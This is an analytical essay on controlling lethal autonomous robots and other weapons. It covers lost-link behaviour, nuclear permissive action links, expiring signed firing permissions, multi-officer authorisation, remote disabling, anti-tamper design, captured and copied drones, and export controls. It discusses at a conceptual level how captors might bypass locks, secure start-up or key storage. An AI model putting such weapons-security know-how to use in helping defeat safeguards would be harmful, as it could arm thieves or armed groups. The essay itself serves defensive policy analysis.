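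Even if the argument showed that nobody could take over the weapon, step 4 would not follow, because safety also depends on being able to stop a mistake. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls lost communications the strongest military case for autonomy, since without it the machine may go inert. It adds that the risk of attacking the wrong thing is also highest then, because no human can call off the attack. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. An operator whose link is down cannot use those five seconds, so the proposal would work in those conditions only if no response counted as a refusal.

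In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for CNAS, Scharre objected that if one autonomous weapon has a flaw, others of the same type are likely to have it too, so large numbers could fail at once. Human operators also make mistakes, but they tend to make different ones, and one operator can react to another's.

Suppose an army sends out 100 robots, and each has a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target. If the failures are independent, the army should expect one failure, and the chance of ten or more is about one in 13 million. If instead one shared flaw causes all the failures and has a 1 percent chance of being triggered, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 robots attack the wrong target together. Measuring only the average failure rate would not distinguish the two cases.

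Remotely steered robots have this problem too, because they also share software, but autonomy removes the chance for 100 operators to stop firing after the first mistake. Running different software on different robots would limit the damage, but Vignard notes that this makes it harder for them to work together. A robot that stops choosing targets when it loses contact also gives some protection, provided the flaw isn't in the code that makes it stop.

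### The reply from forces under constant jamming

Soldiers whose links fail every day can object that requiring a robot to stop when it loses contact rewards the enemy for jamming. A small drone is most likely to lose its signal just before it hits, when it drops behind trees or buildings and comes close to the target's jammer. If every drone broke off at that point, an enemy could protect a vehicle by fitting it with a jammer.

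The usual solution is terminal guidance, in which the operator marks a target on the video, the software locks on to its image, and the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this raised the hit rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a crew would need one or two drones per hit instead of six or seven. The figures are estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but the benefit would be substantial even if they were far too high.

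Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American one-way attack drone, could also pursue a selected target without a data connection, although Just Security reports that operators mostly flew them until the final dive. In Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases, operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones could correct their course after losing the signal. Their onboard vision could identify and prioritise targets, so the software may have influenced some of the operators' choices. Parked bombers on a military airfield are about the easiest case for finishing an attack out of contact, because they don't move and few civilians are nearby.

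Horowitz takes the reply further, arguing that electronic warfare in Ukraine has shown that autonomous weapons are necessary and that the United States must prepare to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications. In his example, a commander authorises an attack, an operator launches a missile, and the missile finds an enemy aircraft when nobody can call it off. In his view, people exercised judgment before the launch, as they do with existing radar-guided missiles.

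This is persuasive for short flights, but the original judgment covers less the longer a weapon is out of contact. A target vehicle moving at 10 metres a second could be anywhere within 600 metres after one minute, an area of about 1.1 square kilometres. After 20 minutes it could be anywhere within 12 kilometres, an area about 400 times as large, where the software could confuse many more people and vehicles with the target. An approval should therefore expire after a time that depends on how fast the target and the people around it can move.

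The evidence from Ukraine is much weaker for drones choosing new targets than for drones finishing approved attacks. Russia's V2U can reportedly choose targets under jamming, but there seem to be no public figures on how often it chooses correctly. Earlier, a 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

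Horowitz thinks autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly on a "cleaner" battlefield, and names an autonomous tank as one of the hardest cases because of the variety of things it could encounter. The patrol robot has the same difficulty, since guards, drivers and cooks pass it all night. An army under heavy jamming has good reason to let a drone finish an attack that a person has just approved, but a base has no comparable reason to let its robot pick targets while out of contact, because its guards can reach the fence on foot.

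## Requiring permission to fire

The patrol robot's own computer locks its gun when it loses contact, so thieves who replaced that computer, or a fault that corrupted its software, could disable the lock. Use control adds a separate lock to the weapon itself, which stays locked until authorised people unlock it, whoever has the machine. The oldest example is the permissive action link (PAL), which keeps a US nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code.

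### The lock on nuclear weapons

In the 1950s the United States feared a Soviet invasion of Western Europe but could not keep a large enough army there to stop one, so it relied on nuclear weapons and stationed many of them with allied forces. Bellovin (2004) writes in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* that the locks on these weapons were originally meant to stop those allies from using them without US consent. The locks would also hinder enemies, terrorists and American troops who had gone rogue or were acting under pressure.

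Congress pressed for firmer control, and President Kennedy agreed in June 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

The US military had strongly opposed the idea. Officers resented the suggestion that anyone needed to guard against them and feared that a lock might keep a weapon from working in war. According to Bellovin, the generals changed their minds because locks let them station nuclear weapons closer to the front. Soviet troops who overran a position would not be able to use the bombs they captured.

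The details of PALs are secret, and Bellovin, who has never held a security clearance, presents his account of the mechanism as a hypothesis. The published principles are fairly clear, however. The lock blocks a path that every detonation must use, probably the high-voltage supply to the detonators. The weapon does not contain the code that unlocks it, so a thief cannot learn the code by taking the lock apart. A tamper-resistant skin protects the parts that a thief might try to reach directly.

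Recent codes have only 6 or 12 digits, but the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong entries. A thief who could enter one code a second without limit could try every six-digit code in under 12 days. With only ten tries, the chance of success is one in 100,000. A robot that receives its codes by radio could not safely copy this feature, because anyone in range could disable it by sending wrong codes. Such a robot needs digital signatures, which are too long to guess even with unlimited tries.

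Fitting the locks took much longer than Kennedy's order implied. The *Document Library* of The President and the Bomb lists a March 1963 memorandum that gave the project the highest national priority. Yet Bellovin reports that in 1974 some US nuclear weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks. He also says US-based strategic missiles had a coded control by then, but that the launch code was eight zeros.

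No one is known to have detonated a nuclear weapon without authority. PALs may be part of the reason, but Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015) points out that guards and secure storage also help explain it.

### Always and never

A code of eight zeros makes sense if the only worry is that a missile might fail to launch when ordered. Commanders want a weapon to always work when ordered and never work otherwise, but measures that help with one aim often harm the other, a problem known as the always/never dilemma. Ackerman (2019), in *The Non-State Dimension of Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, uses "fail impotent" for a weapon that doesn't work when ordered and "fail deadly" for one that works without authorization.

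States can keep the decision to fire with their leaders, which Ackerman calls assertive control, or pass it to commanders in the field, which he calls delegative control. Many arrangements mix the two. For example, leaders may keep the decision unless the enemy cuts their communications, in which case it passes to the field. On a robot, this rule would let an enemy choose when the software gained permission to fire, by jamming communications.

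Ackerman mainly examines how armed groups would command a nuclear weapon if they got one. He cites a study of eight complex terrorist attacks. Leaders kept control in four and delegated it in three. In the other, the attackers followed a fixed script without contacting anyone. A group could also script an attack by a stolen robot, loading a route and a list of targets before sending it out. The robot's owner therefore cannot count on stopping it by jamming the thieves' orders, so the lock has to hold without any signal from outside.

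PALs offer little guidance on what should happen after the lock opens. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that US safeguards focus on preventing unauthorised use before the president authorises a strike, and argues that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike. The president may never authorise a nuclear strike, but the patrol robot might need permission to fire several times a month, so each permission has to be narrow.

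### Permission that expires

A limited permission for the patrol robot could work like this:

1. The guard commander specifies which robot may fire, at what kind of target, in what area and between what times. For example, robot 7 may fire at vehicles just inside the north fence from 02:10 to 02:20.
2. Her device signs the permission with her private key, and the control station transmits it.
3. A small lock beside the gun, separate from the robot's main computer, checks the signature. It also compares the permitted times with its own clock and the permitted area with the robot's position.
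4. If everything matches, the lock closes one of two switches in the firing circuit. The operator's order to engage closes the other, and the gun fires only when both are closed.
5. At 02:20 the lock opens its switch again, without waiting for a message.

The time limit is the easiest of the three to enforce, because the lock needs only a protected clock. The area limit depends on the navigation system, which an outsider may be able to spoof, so the lock should stay shut whenever the robot's position estimates conflict. The limit on target type is the weakest, because it depends on the recognition software's label. This limit can stop an operator with permission to fire only at vehicles from firing at a person, but it won't stop an outsider from fooling the software with a decoy that looks like a vehicle.

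RAND, a US research organisation, outlined a similar system for conventional weapons in *Stealing the Sword* (2007). Once enabled, a weapon would work fully only for a set period or within a set area, then return to its disabled state. The owner could cancel stolen keys, and breaking the lock on one weapon would not help a thief unlock another.

A permission that expires quickly protects better against theft but fails more often. If the commander issued one permission for each 12-hour shift, a robot stolen at a random moment could stay unlocked for another six hours on average. Ten-minute permissions would cut that to five minutes, but she would need 72 of them per shift. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of not arriving, there would be a slightly better than even chance that at least one would fail and leave the gun locked for ten minutes. Sending each permission early and repeating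 it until the robot acknowledges it would prevent most accidental failures, but not failures caused by steady jamming.

Longer permissions are less risky for a robot at a base, because the area limit would trigger the lock once thieves took the robot outside the fence. A robot that roams over a wide area would need shorter permissions.

### Splitting the decision among officers

An insurgent who bribes the guard commander or steals her signing device gets permissions that the lock accepts. The base can reduce this risk by requiring signatures from more than one officer. The lock itself has to count the signatures, because whoever captured the control station could skip a count done there.

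Suppose three officers can sign. Each is reachable with probability 0.95 and compromised with probability 0.01, all independently. If *p* is the probability for one officer, the probability for at least two of the three is 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>3</sup>. With *p* = 0.95, this is the chance that the base can get a permission when it needs one, and with *p* = 0.01, it is the chance that enough officers are compromised for an outsider to get one.

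| Signatures required | The base can get permission | An outsider can get permission |
|---|---|---|
| One named officer | 95% | 1% |
| Any one of the three | 99.99% | 3% |
| Any two of the three | 99.3% | 0.03% |
| All three | 85.7% | One in a million |

Here, requiring any two of the three officers to sign improves both "always" and "never" compared with relying on one officer. Requiring all three makes misuse extremely unlikely, but the base would fail to get permission about one time in seven, and a single compromised officer could block every permission by refusing to sign.

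These gains depend on the officers being independent of one another. If all three use the same radio mast and the same password, they become unreachable together and compromised together, and every row of the table falls back to 95 percent and 1 percent. Even partial dependence greatly increases the risk. Suppose half of each officer's 1 percent risk comes from a shared cause, such as malware on the tablets they all sign with. The risk under the two-of-three rule rises to about 0.5 percent, 17 times the figure in the table. The risk when all three must sign also rises to about 0.5 percent, 5,000 times the figure in the table. Adding a fourth officer with the same kind of tablet would barely help.

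Officers can also fail to judge independently, which better equipment won't fix. If two lieutenants always sign whatever their colonel signs, the three signatures reflect only the colonel's judgment. According to Bellovin, the Soviet Union, which turned down a US offer of PAL technology in 1971, split authority among the military, the KGB and a political officer. People who answer to different organisations are harder to corrupt or intimidate together, though they may take longer to agree.

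Requiring more than one person to authorize firing is practical for a permission that covers several minutes, but not for each shot. One person should always be enough to stop the robot, because a mistaken stop usually does much less harm than a mistaken shot.

### Disabling a stolen robot from a distance

An expiring permission eventually disables a stolen robot, but the owner may want to disable it immediately by sending an order that shuts the lock and erases the robot's keys. If insurgents load the patrol robot onto a truck while its permission is still valid, such an order could make the gun unusable before they reach the gate.

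The order to disable a stolen robot may not get through, because thieves can jam the signal or drive the robot into a tunnel. Remote disabling is therefore a useful addition to expiry but a poor substitute for it, since expiry requires no message.

An outsider could also steal the disabling order and use it against the owner. To take invented figures, suppose an army has 200 robots, thieves steal two a year, and the order reaches one of those two. The order then disables one stolen robot a year. If a single order can disable the whole fleet, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that an enemy obtains it, the army should expect to lose an average of two robots a year this way. The average understates the danger, because the enemy would disable all 200 at once, probably just before an attack.

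If each robot has its own disabling key, a stolen key can disable only that robot. Separating pausing a robot from erasing its keys also helps. Any officer could pause a robot, and the base could undo the pause with a fresh permission. Erasing the keys, which means a trip to the workshop, could require two signatures.

The hardest objection is that if the manufacturer or the exporting state can also disable a robot, it has a veto over the buyer's use of it.

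### The F-35 "kill switch" dispute

Several American allies worried about such a veto in March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine. European news outlets reported that the United States might be able to disable exported F-35s remotely. The F-35 is a crewed jet, but its buyers depend on a foreign supplier's software much as buyers of lethal robots do. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* traces the story to an apparently unsubstantiated rumour on social media.

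Officials in Belgium and Switzerland rejected the claim. The Pentagon office that runs the programme also rejected it on March 18, in a statement quoted in Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025). No public evidence contradicts them.

The denials did not settle the matter, because the United States can ground the jets more slowly by withdrawing support. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains that owners have to send many sealed electronic units to designated facilities for repair and depend on US laboratories for the mission data that helps pilots avoid enemy air defences. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told Breaking Defense that without software updates the jets could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down.

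Israel is the only F-35 buyer to have negotiated the right to operate its jets outside the central logistics network, using its own software and doing its own major maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad. Other buyers risk being cut off. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles and withheld jets that Turkey had already paid for. By mid-March 2025, Portugal and Canada had said they were reconsidering their options for future fighters.

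Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, agreed that the dependency was real but doubted it was the main problem for countries that also rely on the United States for targeting, communications and munitions. That is fair for a long war fought alongside the United States. A fleet that loses support is grounded only after weeks or months, which gives the buyer some time to negotiate or find spares. But if a robot needed fresh permission from its exporter every day, the exporter could disarm it overnight by withholding that permission.

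### Vendors and NSPM-11

The US government has the same worry about its own suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also ordered the update to Directive 3000.09, directs national security agencies to ensure that, without the government's knowledge and approval, no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies are to do this "through contractual clauses or other means". The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that the Biden-era policy the memorandum replaced lacked this provision.

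The clause is stricter than a promise not to interfere, because it covers what a company is able to do. But a vendor that runs a robot's targeting model on its own servers can still switch it off, whatever contract it has signed. Agencies must try to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year, but that penalty would come after the robots had stopped working. Contracts also don't bind adversaries. In practice, the government would have to run the software on its own machines and hold the keys itself.

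The wording doesn't make clear whether a vendor with government approval could disable a system or only modify it. This matters for stolen robots because the manufacturer might be the first to notice that one has been stolen. It would be safer for the manufacturer to report the theft and for the owner to send the disabling order.

The clause protects only US forces. A foreign buyer of American robots would need its own agreement with the United States and a way to check the robots for hidden means of disabling them.

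### Locks on shoulder-fired missiles

Most of the work on use control for conventional arms concerns shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, because one person can carry one and shoot down an airliner. In the 1980s the United States gave several hundred Stinger missiles to Afghan fighters. It later offered $100,000 or more for each missile returned but, according to Small Arms Survey, recovered only a few dozen.

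In 2002 attackers fired Russian-made missiles at an Israeli airliner in Kenya. The next year the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, agreed to put launch controls in newly designed missiles as the technology became available. They also said the controls should not make the missiles less effective for legal users. This condition gave reluctant armies an easy way to refuse the controls.

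Poland had already exported shoulder-fired missiles with coded locks by 2015, when Small Arms Survey found none with a secure control. TWZ's *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use* reports that investigators traced two launch tubes found in eastern Ukraine to a batch of Grom missiles that Poland sold to Georgia in 2007. The Polish government confirmed that Groms had individual starting codes. One tube was empty and seemed to have been fired, so somebody may have bypassed the lock, but it isn't clear who fired the missile or whether they had the code.

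The CIA also worked on a design that would have limited a missile's use to a particular time and place. The Business Standard's *CIA devised way to restrict missiles given to allies* reports that the researcher Jos Wetzels found the design in leaked documents that seemed to date from 2014 and 2015. Wetzels could not tell whether anyone had built it, and he listed weaknesses that insurgents could use to get around it.

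These missiles are unusually hard to lock against unauthorized use. A Stinger has no power until its operator activates a battery that lasts 45 seconds, and crews train to fire within 10 seconds. A satellite-navigation receiver starting with no stored data can take 15 minutes to find its position, so a location check would come too late. Small Arms Survey suggests comparing only the time with a stored expiry date, because the receiver can get the time almost at once. Another option is a battery designed to expire after a few years, but militants have already powered older missiles with improvised batteries.

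The patrol robot avoids these problems because it has power all night, a running clock, a navigation receiver and a radio. Its lock can therefore check a permission long before anyone needs to fire.

Deciding who renews the permissions is as hard for robots as for missiles. If the exporter keeps the renewal equipment, it can veto the buyer's use of the weapons. If the buyer has the equipment, an armed group that overruns the buyer's depot may capture both the weapons and the means to unlock them. Malian and Russian troops, for example, left drone control equipment behind in Kidal. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, governments have been a major source of armed groups' missiles, and perhaps the largest. A government that gives missiles to rebels will presumably give them the codes as well. A simple code lock would then not prevent later misuse, but an expiring permission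 would if the government kept control of renewals.

### Why armies resisted, and whether locks deter

According to RAND, armies resist locks because soldiers suffer if a weapon fails in battle, while the danger from a stolen one falls mostly on civilians, often years later and in another country. Locks also cost money and require training and key management. Soldiers may distrust a weapon designed to stay inert if someone makes a mistake while enabling it.

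RAND dealt with this problem by choosing a weapon that would still be of some use without permission. It proposed locking the guidance system of satellite-guided mortar rounds, so that an unauthorised round would fly like an ordinary, much less accurate one. RAND wanted designers to include the lock from the start, because one added to a finished design is usually easier to get around. A robot can also remain partly useful when its weapon is locked. If the signature were missing, the patrol robot couldn't fire, but it could still drive its route and send video to the base.

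The generals of the 1960s accepted locks when they saw a military benefit, and locking robots has one too. An army could leave a locked robot unattended near the front, or lend it to an ally for a week, with less fear that it would later be used against them. This argument is much weaker for a cheap drone that carries one grenade and flies once, because an armed group can easily build its own.

In RAND's *International Cooperation Needed to Keep Terrorists from Gaining Advanced Weapons* (2007), its lead researcher, James Bonomo, argued that terrorists might overcome locks, but only with significant effort, and that the altered weapons would probably be unreliable. He thought this should be enough to deter them. Ackerman seems to contradict this when he argues that some armed groups might tolerate a weapon that fails deadly. But a badly bypassed lock is more likely to leave a weapon that doesn't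 fire, which even a reckless group has reason to avoid.

Bonomo's prediction is plausible but largely untested, because so few conventional weapons have had such locks. Whether it holds also depends on who is helping the thieves. RAND suggested designing locks to resist individuals and groups with limited support, and considered protection against a national laboratory unnecessary for that purpose. But Hezbollah had Iranian help with its intelligence equipment, and a group with a similar sponsor could send a captured robot to people far better equipped to defeat its lock.

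## Captured, stolen and handed-over robots

Insurgents who drag the patrol robot onto a truck get its locked machine gun, several hundred rounds of ammunition, the encryption keys in its radio, its software and a design they could copy. Anti-tamper design, which makes it harder for a captor to use, alter or learn from a captured machine, protects some of these things much better than others.

| What a captor may gain | Main defence | What the defence cannot do |
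|---|---|---|
| A working weapon | A lock on the gun, and a computer that runs only signed software | Stop someone from fitting a new computer and rewiring the gun |
| Keys that open other robots | A different key in each robot, held in a chip that erases it | Keep a key secret indefinitely in a well-equipped laboratory |
| Software and trained models | Encrypted storage | Hide how the robot behaves while it is running |
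| A design to copy | Recovering or destroying the wreck | Reach every wreck in time |
| Explosives and ammunition | Recovering or destroying the wreck, and loading only what the mission needs | Make explosives harmless by erasing data |

### What each mechanism does

Secure start-up keeps a captor from loading software that ignores the robot's limits:

1. At the factory, the maker puts a short start-up program and the owner's public key in a part of the processor that nobody can rewrite.
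2. When the robot powers up, this program runs first. It checks the digital signature on the next piece of software and runs that software only if the signature is valid.
3. Each piece checks the next in the same way, up to the driving software and the target-recognition model.
4. The processor also rejects any version older than a stored minimum, so a captor can't load an old release with a known flaw.
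5. If a check fails, the robot doesn't start and the firing circuit stays open.

These checks confirm who signed the software, but signed software can still have flaws. A flaw in the permanent program lasts as long as the chip. In 2019 a researcher using the name axi0mX published such a flaw in iPhone models from 2011 to 2017, and Apple could not repair the phones it had already sold. A captor can also get around secure start-up by replacing the whole computer, so the gun still needs its separate lock.

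A protected chip does the calculations that need a key and passes on only the results, so the key never reaches the main computer. Extracting the key takes specialist equipment and can take a long time. In 2010 the engineer Christopher Tarnovsky announced that he had read the secrets in a widely used security chip after months of laboratory work. If a base changes its keys every 30 days, a key extracted that slowly will have expired before the captor gets it. But the method would probably work much faster on the next chip of the same type.

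Erasing a robot's keys when someone tampers with it leaves a captor less time to work. Sensors, such as a mesh of fine wires around the chip, detect an attempt to open it, and the chip then overwrites its keys. A small battery powers the sensors while the robot is off. The keys should sit in memory that goes blank when that battery dies, because otherwise a captor could wait for the sensors to lose power. False alarms would also erase keys. If each of 1,000 robots wrongly erased its keys once in ten years, about two a week would need a trip to the workshop, and some would fail when soldiers needed them.

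Encrypted storage protects the software and models only if the decryption key is kept off the robot. A robot that holds its own key can restart by itself, but a captor can also restart it, show it pictures and learn what its model mistakes for a tank. If the guardhouse sends the key at each start, a robot that has lost power contains only encrypted files. This works for the patrol robot, because a guard can walk over and restart it, but a drone whose computer restarted in mid-air would crash.

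A self-destruct charge could destroy the keys, the design and the ammunition together. But it would also endanger the mechanics who service the robot, and a crash may break the detonator before it can fire. A device that destroys only the key chip and the storage is safer, but the captor would still have the gun.

### Shared and separate keys

Suppose an army has 1,000 robots and loses 20 of them, and captors manage to extract the key from each lost robot with probability 0.1. If every robot uses the same key, the probability that captors obtain it is

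1 − (1 − 0.1)<sup>20</sup> = 0.88

That key would open the 980 robots still in service. If every robot has its own key, captors obtain two keys on average, and each opens only a robot the army has already lost.

Better chips are a poor substitute for separate keys. If they cut the probability of extraction to 0.01 per robot, captors of 20 robots would still have an 18 percent chance of obtaining a shared key. The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If all the robots contain the same chip, and captors either can break that chip or can't, the risk to a shared key is only 10 percent. Separate keys are still safer, because even if captors extracted all 20 keys, none would work on a robot in service.

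Public-key signatures reduce the danger further, because the robot then contains nothing that a captor could use to forge orders. The robot still needs a private key to sign its reports, and a captor who obtained it could send the base false video in the robot's name until the base cancelled the key.

Robots that work as a swarm may need to share a key to communicate. If so, the owner should issue a new key for each mission. Control stations need at least as much protection as the robots, because one station may hold the keys to command every robot assigned to it.

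### The EP-3 landing in China

The best-documented test of these ideas involved a crewed aircraft. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3, which intercepts radio signals. The damaged EP-3 landed on China's Hainan Island with 24 people aboard. The Cryptologic Assessment Team's *EP-3E Collision* (2001), a classified US review that later leaked, found very different outcomes for two kinds of secret.

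The designers of the plane's encryption devices assumed that an enemy would capture some of them, so they made the security of messages depend on keys that changed daily. The crew erased the keys from all 16 devices left aboard, and the NSA replaced almost every exposed key within 15 hours. The review rated the damage to US encryption as low. The equipment for analysing foreign signals had no comparable protection, because the military relied on crews to destroy it before capture.

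This crew could not do so effectively. Investigators thought the crew had enough time to throw everything sensitive overboard, but according to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), only one member had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. The fire axe was too blunt, so crew members dropped laptops on the floor, stamped on them and bent them across a chair. They also tore up paper tapes that held keys, but US experts later showed they could reassemble tape torn that way.

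The key that authenticated GPS data for 250,000 users worldwide took much longer to replace, 11 days. The Cryptologic Assessment Team noted that China could have used it to mislead GPS receivers in that time, although nobody saw signs that it did. The plane was also carrying nearly a month's worth of keys for dates after the flight.

A lethal robot has no crew to erase its data, so it must do so automatically. But the easiest lesson to apply from the EP-3 is to carry less sensitive data. If the patrol robot carries only the keys for one night, its captors cannot get the next week's keys from it.

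### Destroying the wreck

Owners can also keep a lost robot out of enemy hands by reaching it first. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, describes a $23 million Reaper whose fuel system failed in August 2025. Its crew in South Dakota glided it for nearly ten minutes to a forced landing in a country the Air Force has not named. US forces removed the sensitive equipment and destroyed the rest on site. The Air Force disclosed this only a year later.

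This works when the owner knows where the wreck is and can reach it first. After Iran captured the RQ-170 in 2011, President Obama asked for it back, and Iran refused. Dick Cheney, the former vice president, said Obama should have had it destroyed from the air. That would have meant bombing Iran over an unarmed drone without knowing whether its most sensitive parts were still in the wreck. The political risk may be smaller against an armed group, but if the group hides the robot under an apartment block, a strike may be too dangerous for the people living there.

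Destroying wrecks is also impractical when an army loses cheap drones by the hundred. On February 28, 2026, the US military announced the first confirmed combat use of its LUCAS attack drone. Militarnyi's *LUCAS* reports that by March 2 a video online showed one in the Iraqi desert. Sandboxx's *US embraces shanzhai with copycat Iranian drone* says local people had apparently recovered it almost intact.

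### Copying and reusing captured drones

LUCAS is a copy of a captured weapon, Iran's Shahed-136. EurAsian Times' *U.S. “Indispensable” Drones Give Iran a Taste of Its Own Medicine* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, as saying the military had "pulled the guts out" of a Shahed and sent it to America. Anti-tamper protection could have done little to prevent the copying, because the Shahed's main advantage is a cheap, simple design that anyone can learn by taking one apart.

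Iran had done something similar with the RQ-170. In 2014 it displayed a supposed copy, which people familiar with the original said was a mock-up that could not fly. But in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian Saegheh drone that Israeli media described as largely modelled on the RQ-170, and an Israeli air force general called it quite advanced. Iran evidently learned to build an aircraft of roughly that shape. Its claim to have decoded all the captured drone's data is much less certain, and US officials questioned how much it could recover.

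Copying on this scale takes factories and engineers, so armed groups have more to gain from using a captured robot as it is. There seems to be no confirmed case of an armed group using a captured military drone against its owner, and the Skylark that Hamas said it had put into service was unarmed.

The recent reports of reuse involve states. Lenta.ru's *Украинские дроны «Баба Яга» перепрошили и выпустили против ВСУ* (2026) cites a Russian war correspondent who says that Russian technicians install new software on captured Ukrainian drones, including the heavy bombers that Russians call "Baba Yaga", and send them back against Ukrainian forces. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist, confirmed that Russia collects long-range drones that come down intact. 24 Канал's *Росія може використовувати захоплені українські дрони для провокацій у Європі* (2026) adds that Russia is probably repairing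 them and might use them to stage attacks in Europe that look Ukrainian.

Both outlets come from countries at war, and neither report proves that a reused drone hit anything. The claims are still plausible, because if a drone runs any software loaded onto it, a captor needs only new software to reuse it. Secure start-up would force the captor to replace the electronics as well. That is a serious engineering job on a large military drone, but a small one may need only a spare flight computer.

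### What US auditors found

In 1999 the Pentagon told the military services to start using anti-tamper techniques. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed officials from 17 weapon programmes and studied six closely for its report *Defense Acquisitions* (2004). The report described the techniques as a way to delay or discourage exploitation, not prevent it.

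Protection that only delayed an adversary was still expensive. In two programmes, the estimated extra cost was about 10 percent, or $31 million and $56 million. In another, the contractor expected protection to add $3,372 to each unit, and the work contributed to a six-month delay. An extra $3,372 is trivial for a Reaper but more than the price of many small attack drones. The techniques could also damage the systems they were meant to protect. One protective coating made a system malfunction, and when a national laboratory tried to help, its solution melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a coating that worked.

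Managers also disagreed about what to protect. One manager listed 400 critical technologies in a single system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) found that one programme office could treat a technology as critical while another did not. This wastes the money spent protecting one version, since a captor can study the unprotected one.

The rules have since become firmer. The Department of Defense directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) requires people independent of a programme to evaluate its protection, and officials to confirm before export that the weapon meets the requirements. GAO closed both of its 2008 recommendations as implemented, although its note on one describes a manual the department was still writing. GAO later said in a summary that the anti-tamper programme still needed measures of how effective and timely its work was.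 There appear to be no public figures on how long the protections delay a skilled captor. The need for secrecy may justify this, but without such figures outsiders cannot judge whether the 10 percent was well spent.

The policy also has a gap where armed groups are concerned. It applies to "critical program information". DAU's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university, describes this as normally consisting of capabilities unique to the department and necessary for US technological superiority. Some programmes have no such information. A tracked robot built from ordinary parts might therefore need no anti-tamper protection under this policy, even though insurgents would want it for its machine gun rather than for any advanced technology.

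### Theft, corrupt sales and gifts

A robot stolen from storage is more useful to an armed group than one captured in battle, because it is undamaged and its batteries, ammunition and manuals may be stored nearby. If a corrupt storekeeper sells the robot with its keys, the buyers don't have to open it, so its tamper sensors aren't triggered.

Most of the remedies are the ones banks use for their vaults. The base can store robots, ammunition and keys in separate buildings, require two people to open each, and count everything often. If thefts happen at random times, a base that counts yearly discovers them six months late on average, while one that counts weekly discovers them in three or four days. The base can automate part of the count by having its computer send each parked robot a new random number over a cable every night, which the robot signs with its private key. A storekeeper who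 could falsify a ledger can't produce that signature once the robot is gone. He could still remove the gun and leave the robot's computer plugged in, so someone also has to inspect the robots.

None of these safeguards helps when a state gives robots to an armed group, along with the keys, spare parts and training. Iran shared its Shahed drone with Hezbollah, according to Oman Observer's *The cheap drones shaping the war with Iran* (2026). 1News' *The irony of the US repurposing Iranian drone tech to attack Iran* (2026) reports that the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed group in Yemen, used the Shahed before Russia did. In January 2026 Lebanese television showed three Tu-143s, Soviet-designed jet reconnaissance drones, which it said the Lebanese army had found in an underground Hezbollah facility. The Aviationist's *Lebanese Army Captures Hezbollah's Tu-143 Jet Drones* (2026) notes that Israel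 had reported in 2024 that Hezbollah was converting such drones. Armed groups don't build Soviet jet drones themselves, so the Tu-143s almost certainly came from a state's stocks, whether they were given, sold or looted.

### Export controls and end-use checks

Export controls are meant to keep weapons from states that might pass them on. Chertoff (2018), in *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation*, proposed adding military autonomous weapon systems and their critical components to the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members also discussed launch controls for shoulder-fired missiles. Companies would need a licence to export listed items, and governments would report transfers and refusals to one another. He thought armed groups might adopt such weapons more readily than professional armies, because unpredictable behaviour matters less to a group that wants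 to kill indiscriminately.

Chertoff addressed the objection that controls on autonomy would hamper civilian research. In 2013 Wassenaar's members added surveillance software to the list in such broad terms that the rule also covered tools for fixing security flaws, and they did not agree to correct it until December 2017. Chertoff proposed defining the controlled items carefully, which he expected to be easier for weapons that few countries make. But an exporter could ship a semi-autonomous robot and make it autonomous later with a software update. He suggested that the definition could also cover nearly autonomous weapons, which would close this loophole but restrict more technology with civilian uses.

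Critics also argued that controls would miss the main way armed groups get such weapons, which is by modifying commercial drones. Chertoff replied that blueprints are not enough without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from experience. He pointed out that Islamic State's drones were crude and that its chemical weapons drew on nearly two decades of work by Iraqi militants.

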